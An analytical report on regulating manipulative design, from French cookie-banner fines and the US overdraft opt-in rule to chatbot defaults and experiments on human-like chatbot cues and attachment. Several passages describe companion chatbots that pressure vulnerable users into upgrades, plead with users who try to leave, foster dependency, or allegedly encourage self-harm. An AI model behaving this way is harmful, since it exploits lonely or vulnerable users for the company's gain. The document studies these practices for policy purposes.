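The French cookie cases were simpler to prove. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes this to mean that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. Google's sites, including YouTube, let visitors accept all cookies with one click but made them go through several menu items to refuse. The Verge reported that French Facebook users who wanted to refuse cookies first had to click a button labelled "Accept cookies".

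In December 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google and Facebook the equivalent of about $170 million and $68 million over their cookie banners and gave them three months to change the banners in France. An official could establish the violation by opening the page and counting the clicks needed to refuse cookies. The CNIL did not have to show what the companies had intended or how many users had accepted cookies because of the design. Google announced a redesign in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU, not only in France.

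The fines were part of a campaign that also included 94 formal orders. According to the CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them*, inspectors check whether a site obeys a refusal as well as whether the button is easy to find. The agency's evaluation of its work from 2020 to 2022, summarised in GRC Report's *The Impact of CNIL's Action Plan on Cookies (2020-2022)*, found that more people refused cookies, French websites used advertising trackers less intensively, and more sites placed no third-party cookies. These are the most important outcomes, but the evidence for them comes from the CNIL's assessment of its own work.

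### Whether websites changed

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) is the longest measurement of how cookie banners changed. One of its five authors, Toubiana, works at the CNIL. The study used web archives to reconstruct how 11,364 sites in 30 European countries looked at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% six years later.

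The timing in France suggests that the fines helped increase compliance. The number of compliant French sites rose by 16% by March 2022, soon after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook, and by a further 22% by September, after Google announced its new banner. The researchers saw no similar jump when the CNIL published its cookie recommendation in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021.

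Across countries, however, compliance tracked whether a regulator had published guidance more closely than it tracked the number of cookie cases. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, Dimova and colleagues calculated a score of 0.62 for guidance and 0.42 for cases. Denmark had the highest compliance in 2024, at 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Spain had the most cases, 74, and 43% compliance. Slovakia also reached 43%, with no recorded cases and no guidance of its own.

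These correlations do not establish causation, because a country that cares about privacy may have both active regulators and careful website owners. Slovakia may have benefited from enforcement elsewhere, as the researchers suggest. Most plausibly, willing companies learn what to do from guidance and the others comply because of a large fine, even in countries whose own regulators do very little.

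Even the threat of a complaint had some effect. In May 2021 the privacy campaign group noyb targeted 500 sites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, contacting the owners before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the trend. The researchers' software found only about half of the banners visible to a person, and it did not always recognise when a reject button was missing. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, labelled screenshots by hand instead. In December 2024 they visited 2,579 sites from internet addresses in Paris and New York. For visitors from Paris, 61% of banners on EU sites had "accept"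 and "reject" on the first page, about twice the share that Dimova and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of sites, since half of the EU sites in the hand-labelled sample were among the most popular.

Grossman and colleagues also compared their results with earlier studies. The samples differ, so small changes mean little, but most of the changes they found are large.

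| Design on EU sites | Earlier measurement | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Accept" and "reject" both on the first page | 3% of banners (2018) | 61% of banners |
| Refusal possible only through a settings menu | 62% of banners (2020) | 22% of banners |
| Options already set to allow tracking | 47% to 56% of banners (2019) | 1% of banners |
| Visitors must pay or accept tracking | 0.7% of sites (first study, published 2022) | 6.3% of sites |

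The near disappearance of preselected options is the clearest success. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the company Planet49, that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent. By 2022 the share of preselected options had dropped to about 2%. The ruling worked so well partly because checking whether a box is ticked when the page loads requires no interpretation.

A further result suggests that many companies comply only where they expect someone to check. Of 1,003 EU sites reachable from both cities, 139 showed American visitors a different banner or, in most cases, none, although the GDPR protects those visitors too.

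### New tricks in place of old ones

The last row of the table shows a new design, charging users who refuse tracking, spreading while the older ones declined. Regulators have not agreed on whether this gives users a fair choice. An Austrian court confirmed in August 2025 that the newspaper *Der Standard* had broken data protection law with such a scheme, according to PPC Land's *French users show willingness to pay for ad free digital services*, which expected further appeals.

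Websites have also made "accept" more eye-catching than "reject" without hiding either. Grossman and colleagues measured this with a computer vision model that scores how strongly each part of an image draws attention. They counted a banner as manipulative if its "accept" button scored at least 7% higher than the other buttons. Of 894 banners that complied with the rules on which buttons to offer, 38% met this threshold. A check for highlighted buttons alone would have caught only 27%, because designers also vary the position and size of buttons or replace a button with a plain link.

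This substitution does not cancel out what the regulators achieved. If the ranking by Farronato and colleagues holds, a site that moves its "reject" button to the first page and then colors "accept" blue has probably replaced a strong dark pattern with a weak one. Paywalls are more worrying, since refusing now takes money as well as effort.

Some cookie banners fail in ways that users cannot see. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) checked 14,000 sites in 2025 with software that clicked through each banner and recorded the cookies before and afterwards. On 23% of the EU banners, cookies remained or appeared after the software had refused them. On 61%, refusing took more clicks than accepting or was impossible.

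These numbers may be inaccurate. The software found no banners with a highlighted "accept" button, which is hard to reconcile with the 38% that Grossman and colleagues found months earlier by a more careful method. The count of fake refusals may also include cookies that a site may lawfully keep without consent. Even so, the fake refusals show that inspecting settings is not enough. A well-placed "reject" button can still do nothing, so the CNIL was right to test whether sites obey the user's choice.

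California's experience is similar. Its privacy law was the first in the United States to ban certain dark patterns explicitly, and it lets people tell a business to stop selling or sharing their data. For *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) tried to opt out on 330 sites in March 2024. Nearly 30% of the requests failed, could not go through or ended with an unclear status. Some sites required only a few clicks, while others required a long form and a lot of personal information. Most sites used at least one dark pattern, and the patterns included some that the law clearly prohibited and others that it did not mention.

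The researchers used an invented Californian, which may have caused a few of the failures. They also left out sites with no opt-out link, which would probably have looked worse. The study has no comparable count from before the ban, so it cannot show whether matters improved. Strahilevitz, who helped draft the regulations, has since worked on that question. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he and his colleagues have found that the rules are working but that companies exploit the gaps with designs nobody had anticipated.

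### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, has had more difficulty with designs that affect people gradually. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that users took as proof of a verified account. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications made the app addictive, in breach of the act. The Commission had opened each case about two years earlier.

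Like the French banners, the checkmark looked the same to every user, and the Commission could explain in a sentence why it misled them. But infinite scroll doesn't deceive TikTok users, who know that another video is coming. Any harm comes from hundreds of small decisions to keep watching.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that EU law is poorly suited to this kind of harm. Under both the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces and the older directive on unfair commercial practices, the test is whether a design impaired a particular decision. A separate duty requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own design, but in three rounds of assessments they wrote mostly about users who post harmful material. Albert and colleagues want a ban on design that systematically serves the company at the user's expense. This would cover more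 of the problem, but proving that a whole product works against its users is far harder for a regulator than counting clicks.

### Cases against AI products

The first cases involving AI products have mostly applied existing law to familiar conduct. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, which had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the increase or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper "Classic" plan that excluded Copilot. Subscribers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. A court can decide the case from the emails and cancellation screens without examining what Copilot writes, much as an American court could have decided the Amazon case.

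Italy's action against Replika dealt more directly with the chatbot itself, but on data protection grounds. In 2025 the Italian authority fined the company €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists three reasons: inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and poor transparency about how the company used that data. The authority could establish these failings from the sign-up process and the company's documents, without having to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone.

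Three organisations complained to the FTC about Replika's maker, Luka, in January 2025. They alleged that Luka used fake testimonials and deceptive marketing, and exploited users' vulnerabilities to pressure them to buy upgrades. The testimonial claim falls under ordinary advertising law, but the pressure claim is newer because Replika makes some of its offers within what the user experiences as a relationship. The FTC does not have to act on such a complaint, so the filing shows what campaigners think the law covers, not what a court would accept.

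Private lawsuits have also ended without a ruling on design. In January 2026, families settled five wrongful-death cases involving Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Mills reports that the families had alleged explicit messages and encouragement of self-harm, both of which are outputs.

Changing a companion app can also hurt its users in a way that changing a cookie banner cannot. When Replika restricted romantic conversation under regulatory pressure in February 2023, users reported grief. A regulator that orders a company to change how a chatbot talks to users may need to give them warning or phase in the change, particularly if the users who most need protection are also the most attached to the chatbot.

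### What carries over to chatbots

Much of the older enforcement practice applies unchanged to chatbot apps. Subscribers to a companion app see a price page and a cancellation menu, and officials can count the clicks these require, as the CNIL did on YouTube. They can do the same for a switch that controls whether the company trains on users' chats, provided someone also checks that the switch works.

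Pressure within a conversation is harder to prove than pressure from a fixed interface. Every French visitor saw the same Google banner, so one screenshot was good evidence of what millions of people saw. A companion chatbot might plead with one lonely user who says goodnight but let another leave without protest. A screenshot of the pleading would prove only that it happened once, so a regulator would need a large sample of replies, as for any level 3 rule, and would have to compare different kinds of user.

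Internal records would therefore matter even more than they did against Amazon, but they may contain less evidence. Amazon's staff had discussed unwanted sign-ups because people had designed the pages that produced them, whereas a chatbot can become clingy through training without anyone asking for it. The most useful evidence might be the company's own tests, if they show that it knew one version of a model kept vulnerable users talking longer and released it anyway.

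Regulators would also have to choose the right company to act against. Many websites buy their cookie banners from specialist suppliers. In 2024, 55% of the banners from one large supplier, Cookiebot, had a reject option, compared with 13% of those from another, Cookies Consent. Dimova and colleagues found that the suppliers barely responded to enforcement, which regulators usually directed at the owners of individual sites. An app built on another company's model raises the same problem. If regulators fine the app maker, it may rewrite its instructions to the chatbot while the model's developer goes on supplying the same model to everyone else.

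Checking whether a remedy has worked would also be harder with chatbots. Archives let researchers reconstruct banners from 2018, but no public archive shows how a withdrawn chatbot would have answered a particular user. Unless the company keeps the old model and its instructions, nobody can repeat the test that revealed the problem and compare the results. An order against a chatbot maker should therefore require it to preserve both.

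Albert and colleagues propose a change that would help with several of these difficulties. Once there are signs of an unfair practice, the company would have to explain its design and hand over the relevant evidence. This would save the regulator little work on a cookie banner, but it could decide a case about a chatbot, because only the company has the training records and the full range of conversations. The rule would be hard on a developer that honestly cannot explain why its model discourages users from leaving, but would also give it a strong reason to look for the problem before launch.

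## Default settings and how companies can undo them

When the EU's highest court ruled against pre-ticked consent boxes, it removed a default companies had chosen. A legislature can go further and set the default itself, for example by requiring a chatbot's romantic persona to stay off until the user turns it on. This protects people who never open the settings menu while leaving the feature available to everyone else. But the rule works only if people keep the default, and the company may have good reason to persuade them to change it.

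### Why people keep defaults

Keeping a default takes no effort, whereas changing it means finding the right menu and understanding the options. People may also take the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it thought it suited most users. They also tend to feel that giving up something they already have is a loss. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues call these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019).

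Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when they had to select it. In a study of organ donation, 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Most of the gap therefore came from the "no" default, which held back people who would have agreed if someone had asked them. Some people who would like a chatbot feature will probably also not use it if it is off by default.

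A default does very little when people have no reason to keep it. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes an experiment in which changing the default was easy and free, people had never lived with it, and nothing suggested that it was advice. The default had little or no effect on what they chose.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

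The results varied widely. The default had the expected effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than choices about the environment, and they had more effect when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. A company would weaken the implied advice if it told customers that it had adopted a default only because the law required it.

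Researchers also dispute how much to trust published studies of this kind. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so averaging published studies can exaggerate an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they advise caution because such tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

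The evidence for nudges in general looks weaker. A nudge changes how a choice is presented while leaving all the options open, and defaults are one kind. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to either 0.12 or 0.23, depending on how publications with several results were handled. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later review of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect of nudges was also indistinguishable from zero after correction.

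However, some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects. Since 91% of the results in the data are positive, a curve centred near zero fits only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did little and a minority did a lot. The blog estimates that about 70% of the statistically significant positive results would hold up in an exact repeat. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated an effect of 0.58 for defaults alone, based on 14 results, with a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

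Defaults probably change behaviour, but legislators can't use an average effect from pensions and organ donation to predict how a default would perform in a companion app. Knowing when defaults fail would be more useful to them.

### The overdraft rule

The employer, the pension provider and most employees all gained from higher enrolment in the retirement plans, so they were content for the default to stick. Willis, a law professor, argues that defaults copied from this success fail when the company opposes the default and has access to customers who find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want. Willis calls such defaults "slippery". The main example is a rule on American bank accounts.

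An overdraft occurs when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fee. Among banks that a federal regulator studied in 2006, the typical overdraft on a debit card purchase was $20 and the typical fee was $27. For a customer who repaid after a week, the fee amounted to an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. Three quarters of customers never overdrew. The 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of the fees, and a disproportionate number of them had low incomes.

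In 2010 regulators made overdraft coverage opt-in for cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. They expected most people to keep the default, citing the research on retirement plans. To prevent evasion, they required banks to give customers a separate notice about the fees, obtain their explicit agreement, and offer the same account terms to those who declined.

Many banks responded with a sales campaign. They mailed stamped reply cards, let customers sign up by pressing a button on a cash machine, and stationed staff beside the machines to recommend it. Banks kept making offers to customers who said no, and some customers could not reach their online accounts until they had answered. In one survey, almost half of those who had signed up said they did so partly to end the marketing. In a notice, one bank told customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, using their reluctance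 to give up what they already had to steer them away from the new default. Banks concentrated on frequent overdrafters, who brought in the most money, and telephoned them at home.

Banks also benefited from customers' confusion. Nearly two thirds of people who had signed up said one reason was to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty per cent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey, more than half of the people who had paid a fee covered by the rule did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

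The people who signed up were often the ones who stood to lose most. At a group of large banks, customers had turned on the coverage for 15% of all accounts by the end of 2010, but for 45% of accounts overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year. At the banks with the most sign-ups, coverage of these frequently overdrawn accounts reached 66%. By one estimate, banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

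Willis's claim that the rule "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters is somewhat too harsh. The revenue figure includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover, and the average fee rose from $27 to between $30 and $35. More than half of the heaviest users at those large banks had stayed out of the scheme by the end of 2010. Still, the default gave the weakest protection to the group that regulators most wanted to help.

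More than three quarters of people who had overdrawn in the past year said in a survey that they would rather have the card declined than pay a $35 fee. Among those who had overdrawn more than ten times, the share was smaller but still over half. The large minority of these heavy users who disagreed may have wanted the coverage, since a person with no cash may value an expensive loan. A good default rule has to let them choose it.

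### What chatbots do by default

With chatbots, the company usually chooses the default and has no need to undo it. A study of privacy policies found that six leading American companies feed users' chats back into their models, and only some let users refuse (Stanford University, 2025). Anthropic made training on users' chats the default for its chatbot, Claude, in September 2025. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* describes the same default for personal ChatGPT accounts, and its *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* covers the company's web browser. The table's entries for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI draw on Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*.

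| Product | Training on the user's data | Details |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | On by default | Users can opt out, but only for new conversations |
| ChatGPT, business and education plans | Off by default | The same default applies to companies that build on OpenAI's models |
| ChatGPT Atlas, content of web pages visited | Off by default | Users can turn it on only if training on chats is also on |
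| Claude, consumer accounts | On by default | Users can opt out |
| Copilot, personal accounts | On by default | Users can change it in the settings |
| Copilot, work and school accounts | Off | Users see no switch |
| Meta AI, American users | On | No simple switch |

Whether a company trains its AI on a customer's data by default depends largely on who the customer is. Businesses can negotiate contracts or switch providers, and they get products that don't train on their data. Individuals' data is used for training unless they change the settings. OpenAI and Microsoft could evidently run their chatbots with training off for everyone, although they would then have less data for improving their models.

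The wording and effects of these settings also matter. ChatGPT's switch is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", so a user who turns it off must refuse what sounds like a public service. Opting out may not be final. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that at two or more providers, a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. A user who clicks to complain about a bad answer therefore also makes the chat available for training. At another provider, agreeing to training also extends storage from 30 days to five years.

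Memory is controlled separately from training, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* warns that memories and connected apps stay active after a user turns training off. A user can keep a conversation out of both memory and training by starting a temporary chat, but OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* tells users to choose this before the conversation begins. Willis describes an old version of Microsoft's web browser that similarly required people who objected to tracking to opt out every time they started the program. Meta has begun to introduce its own private mode, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). These modes help people who already know that a conversation is sensitive, but many conversations become sensitive only partway through.

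Personality also has a default, which applies to anyone who never uses the style menu. No company appears to publish how many users change this or the other settings, so outsiders cannot tell whether people keep the defaults because they like them or because they never noticed them.

### Two proposals for an impersonal default

JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, wants the law to set a chatbot's default personality, with limited sycophancy, no human-like manner and no romantic or sexual conversation. Users would need an account to reach any other version. Features such as follow-up questions would also stay off until the user turned them on. For minors with accounts, intimate features would be off, and parents could loosen the restrictions. The commission made these suggestions after two chatbot bills failed in Virginia's 2026 session, as its chief policy analyst explained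 in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026).

An account is a weak barrier for adults, and many companies want people to create one anyway because it lets them sell subscriptions and send messages. A company whose main product is the intimate version of a companion app could put the choice on its sign-up form, where accepting the default takes as many clicks as rejecting it. Banks did this with new customers, and by 2012 some large banks had signed up more than half of their new accounts. JCOTS does not propose limiting how often, or in what words, a company may invite users to leave the default.

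Chatbots are also far better placed to make that invitation than banks were. A bank had to reach its customers at a cash machine, whereas a chatbot may talk to a user every evening. It could offer the intimate version just after the user has described a lonely weekend, and word the offer to suit that user. A default rule for chatbots therefore needs a second rule on how the company may ask users to switch, perhaps confining the request to a neutral settings page.

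The advocacy group ARI proposes a stricter default for users under 18. The chatbot would consistently identify itself as an automated system and use an informational tone. It would not express emotions, promise loyalty or simulate a personality. Only a verified guardian could change the setting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would test different kinds of reply and issue guidance.

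ARI supports its plan by citing the default effect, stating that users "overwhelmingly stick to pre-set configurations". The overdraft case shows that this claim is too confident when a company wants users to switch. But in practice the plan bans teenagers from using the human-like version unless a parent allows it, so it depends less on inertia than ARI suggests. Willis lists this kind of intermediary among the ways to keep users in a default, and New York's restricted version for users of unknown age works similarly, with an age check instead of a parent's approval.

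Willis warns that the rules needed to hold a default in place often restrict people's choices, even though the appeal of a default was that it left them free to choose. That seems acceptable for a 12-year-old but much harder to justify for an adult. ARI's plan also has a large exception that would let a company offer the human-like version to minors from the start if the FTC found that the company had completed robust safety testing. The protection would then depend on the quality of the tests.

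### Off by default or an off switch

A legislature can also let a company leave a feature on by default but require an off switch. Users have the same options as they would if the law required the feature to be off by default, but inertia now favors the company. If a feature is off by default, the company has to persuade people to turn it on. If the law requires only a switch, users have to find it, decide that they have a problem and act, and the company can keep nearly all of them by doing nothing.

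Article 17 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for unbroken daily use and certain interactions with AI. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that companies would largely have to provide an off switch for these addictive features. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

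Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, finds this reasoning hard to accept. People may enjoy a service without wanting its maker to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. Domínguez de Olazábal also predicts a repeat of what happened with cookie banners. Companies would bury the controls among confusing settings, users would grow tired of them, and industry would cite that frustration as a reason to weaken the law. A company might also defend a manipulative feature in court by pointing out that users could have switched it off.

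The comparison with cookie banners is partly fair because both systems make users do the work. But the proposed act also blacklists ten designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A similar ban might have stopped much of the banks' overdraft campaign. The act would therefore give defaults the protection they need against nagging, but it would leave the addictive features switched on.

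The Commission's worry about the consumer experience also has some merit, because the organ donation study suggests that an "off" default leaves some people opted out who would have said yes. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in system. That is weak evidence of what the public wants, since people who answer consultations are rarely typical and the figure leaves out those who opposed any action.

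### Why the heaviest users matter most

The number of people who keep a default can be a badly misleading measure of how much good it does. In a hypothetical example, a companion app has 1,000 users, and one of its features causes 100 units of harm a year. Fifty heavy users bear 60 of those units, and the other 950 bear 40. A new law makes the feature opt-in, after which 40 of the heavy users and 60 of the others turn it on.

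| | Users | Harm before the rule | Users who turn the feature on | Harm after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Other users | 950 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

The number of people exposed to the feature falls by 90%, but harm falls by only about half. Each heavy user suffers 1.2 units of harm, nearly thirty times as much as any other user, so the 40 heavy users who turn the feature back on account for most of the remaining harm. If the 100 people who turned it on had been representative of all users, only five would have been heavy users, and harm would also have fallen by 90%.

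In this example, an off switch would reduce harm as much as the default only if heavy users were by far the most willing to give the feature up. That is unlikely, because they are the most attached to it and the company has the most to gain from keeping them. If 40 heavy users and 60 others switched the feature off, harm would again fall by about half. If a cross-section of 100 users switched it off, harm would fall by only 10%.

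A regulator should therefore ask a company what share of its heaviest users have turned a feature on, as the American consumer finance regulator did with overdrafts. If the regulator looked only at the share of all users who kept the default, this rule would seem almost completely successful. The example also illustrates why Willis thinks a default that companies oppose needs support from rules on the product itself. If a second rule, such as a limit on the feature's most harmful uses, halved the harm to the 40 heavy users who had turned it on, total harm would drop from 50.5 units to 26.5.

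## Human-like presentation

The case for impersonal defaults like those of JCOTS and ARI, and for New York's ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings when talking to minors, rests on three claims: that human-like cues make a chatbot seem more human, make people trust it more, and harm people. The evidence for each claim is very different.

### The cues a designer controls

| Cue | Example | Why it might matter |
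|---|---|---|
| Name and face | "Alex" and a human portrait, instead of "bot#156" and a picture of a computer | Gives a quick impression of a person |
| Voice and timing | A warm spoken reply, or a pause as if someone were typing | Carries emotion and imitates the rhythm of human conversation |
| The word "I" | "I think you should call her" | Implies that somebody holds the opinion |
| Claimed feelings or experiences | "I missed you today" | Invites confidences in return and may make the user feel responsible for the chatbot |
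| Claimed relationship | "My darling" | Gives the user a role, such as friend or partner |
| Remembered confidences | A question about an operation the user mentioned two months ago | Makes separate chats feel like one relationship |
| Simulated empathy | "That must have been frightening" | Makes the user feel understood |

Researchers expect these cues to work in different ways. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) classes names and portraits as simple signals that people process without much thought, whereas a friendly conversational style engages slower, more deliberate processing. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) summarises earlier work on robots and chatbots, which found that names, first-person pronouns and emotive language raise trust but can seem uncanny when a system's abilities do not match them. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*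 (2026), OpenAI noticed signs of attachment in early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, with testers saying things such as "This is our last day together".

### Seeming human

The claim that cues make a chatbot seem more human has the best support. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o that had one, both or neither of two sets of cues. The first set was a human name and icon, an informal tone and varying delays. The second was warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher than the version with neither, and each set alone added about 0.2 points. People did not rate the more human-like versions as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

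Removing such cues would still leave much of the human-like impression. In a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, the same researchers instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions, and told participants that it was a chatbot. Even so, 68% called it somewhat or completely human-like. Asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 23% the speed of the replies, and fewer than 0.5% consciousness. It would be much harder for a law to forbid fluent conversation than to forbid a phrase such as "I missed you".

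Heavy-handed cues can also backfire. Anthis and two colleagues at Google generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot showed one of 16 behaviours, such as claiming a romance with the user or describing its past. They then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in four countries, to rate the chatbots. In the larger group, companion-like behaviour made the chatbots seem slightly less human, less likable and less trustworthy. Claims of a relationship with the user had some of the largest effects. But participants were rating conversations they had not taken part in, and a person who has used an app for a year may respond differently when it calls them by a pet name.

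### Trust

Human-like cues have had little effect on trust in most of these experiments. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this effect with a game for real rewards, in which participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to rule out even a fairly small average effect. However, participants wrote more to the human-like version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

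Competence seems to affect trust in a chatbot much more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 people, mostly students. Trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, while competence had no clear effect on them.

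Other experiments had similar results. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a warm style changed emotional trust by only 0.03 points out of seven. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities and found no significant overall difference in trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions even trusted the models' answers less than people whose video presented them as tools.

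These averages conceal some differences. In the six-country experiment, human-like design raised Brazilians' stated trust in AI, while one version of it lowered trust among Japanese participants. Neither result is firm, because each version was tested on only about 100 people per country. Also, the conversations were about everyday matters such as food, and someone asking about a lump in their breast might respond differently to a soothing manner. Still, legislators who want to stop people from trusting chatbots too much should probably not start with names and portraits.

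### Attachment

The strongest evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. To vary how far a chatbot tries to form a relationship with the user, they computed a mathematical adjustment, called a steering vector, and added it to a language model's internal calculations or subtracted it from them. Adding it produced humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They created five versions of the same model, at settings from −1 to +1.

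The researchers then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
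| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

People also enjoyed the friendlier versions less over time. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting with the chatbot grew over the same month. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early signal of dependency. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one. Among people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the figure was one additional person for every 11.

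This pattern is not a diagnosis, and the experiment found almost no average difference between the friendlier versions and the others in depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness or social contact. The margins of error allow for an average effect of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Over a month of short daily chats, a human-like manner made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off.

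The experiment also suggests that a weak rule could increase attachment. Attachment peaked at a setting of about +0.5 and fell again at +1, where the displays of emotion apparently put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about +0.3. If a law banned only the most extreme behaviour, such as declarations of love, a companion app at +1 could comply by moving to about +0.5, where attachment is strongest. An impersonal default such as ARI's would avoid this problem.

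Half the participants had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, by three points, but most other outcomes hardly changed. New York's memory rule and the default in the EU's KIDS Act may therefore do more to protect children's privacy than to prevent them from becoming dependent on chatbots.

The experiment does not show which cue caused the effect, because the steering vector changed all the cues together. None of the other experiments described here removed only the word "I". It is therefore unclear from this evidence how much New York's abandoned ban on first-person pronouns would have achieved.

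### Voice, loneliness and the heaviest users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used software to detect signs of emotion, such as affection or loneliness, in more than three million real conversations without anyone reading the text. In a preliminary sample, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. This might suggest a voice draws emotion out of people.

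The companion experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned people to typed chat, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The typed conversations contained the most emotion. This points to a different explanation, that people who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice when they can.

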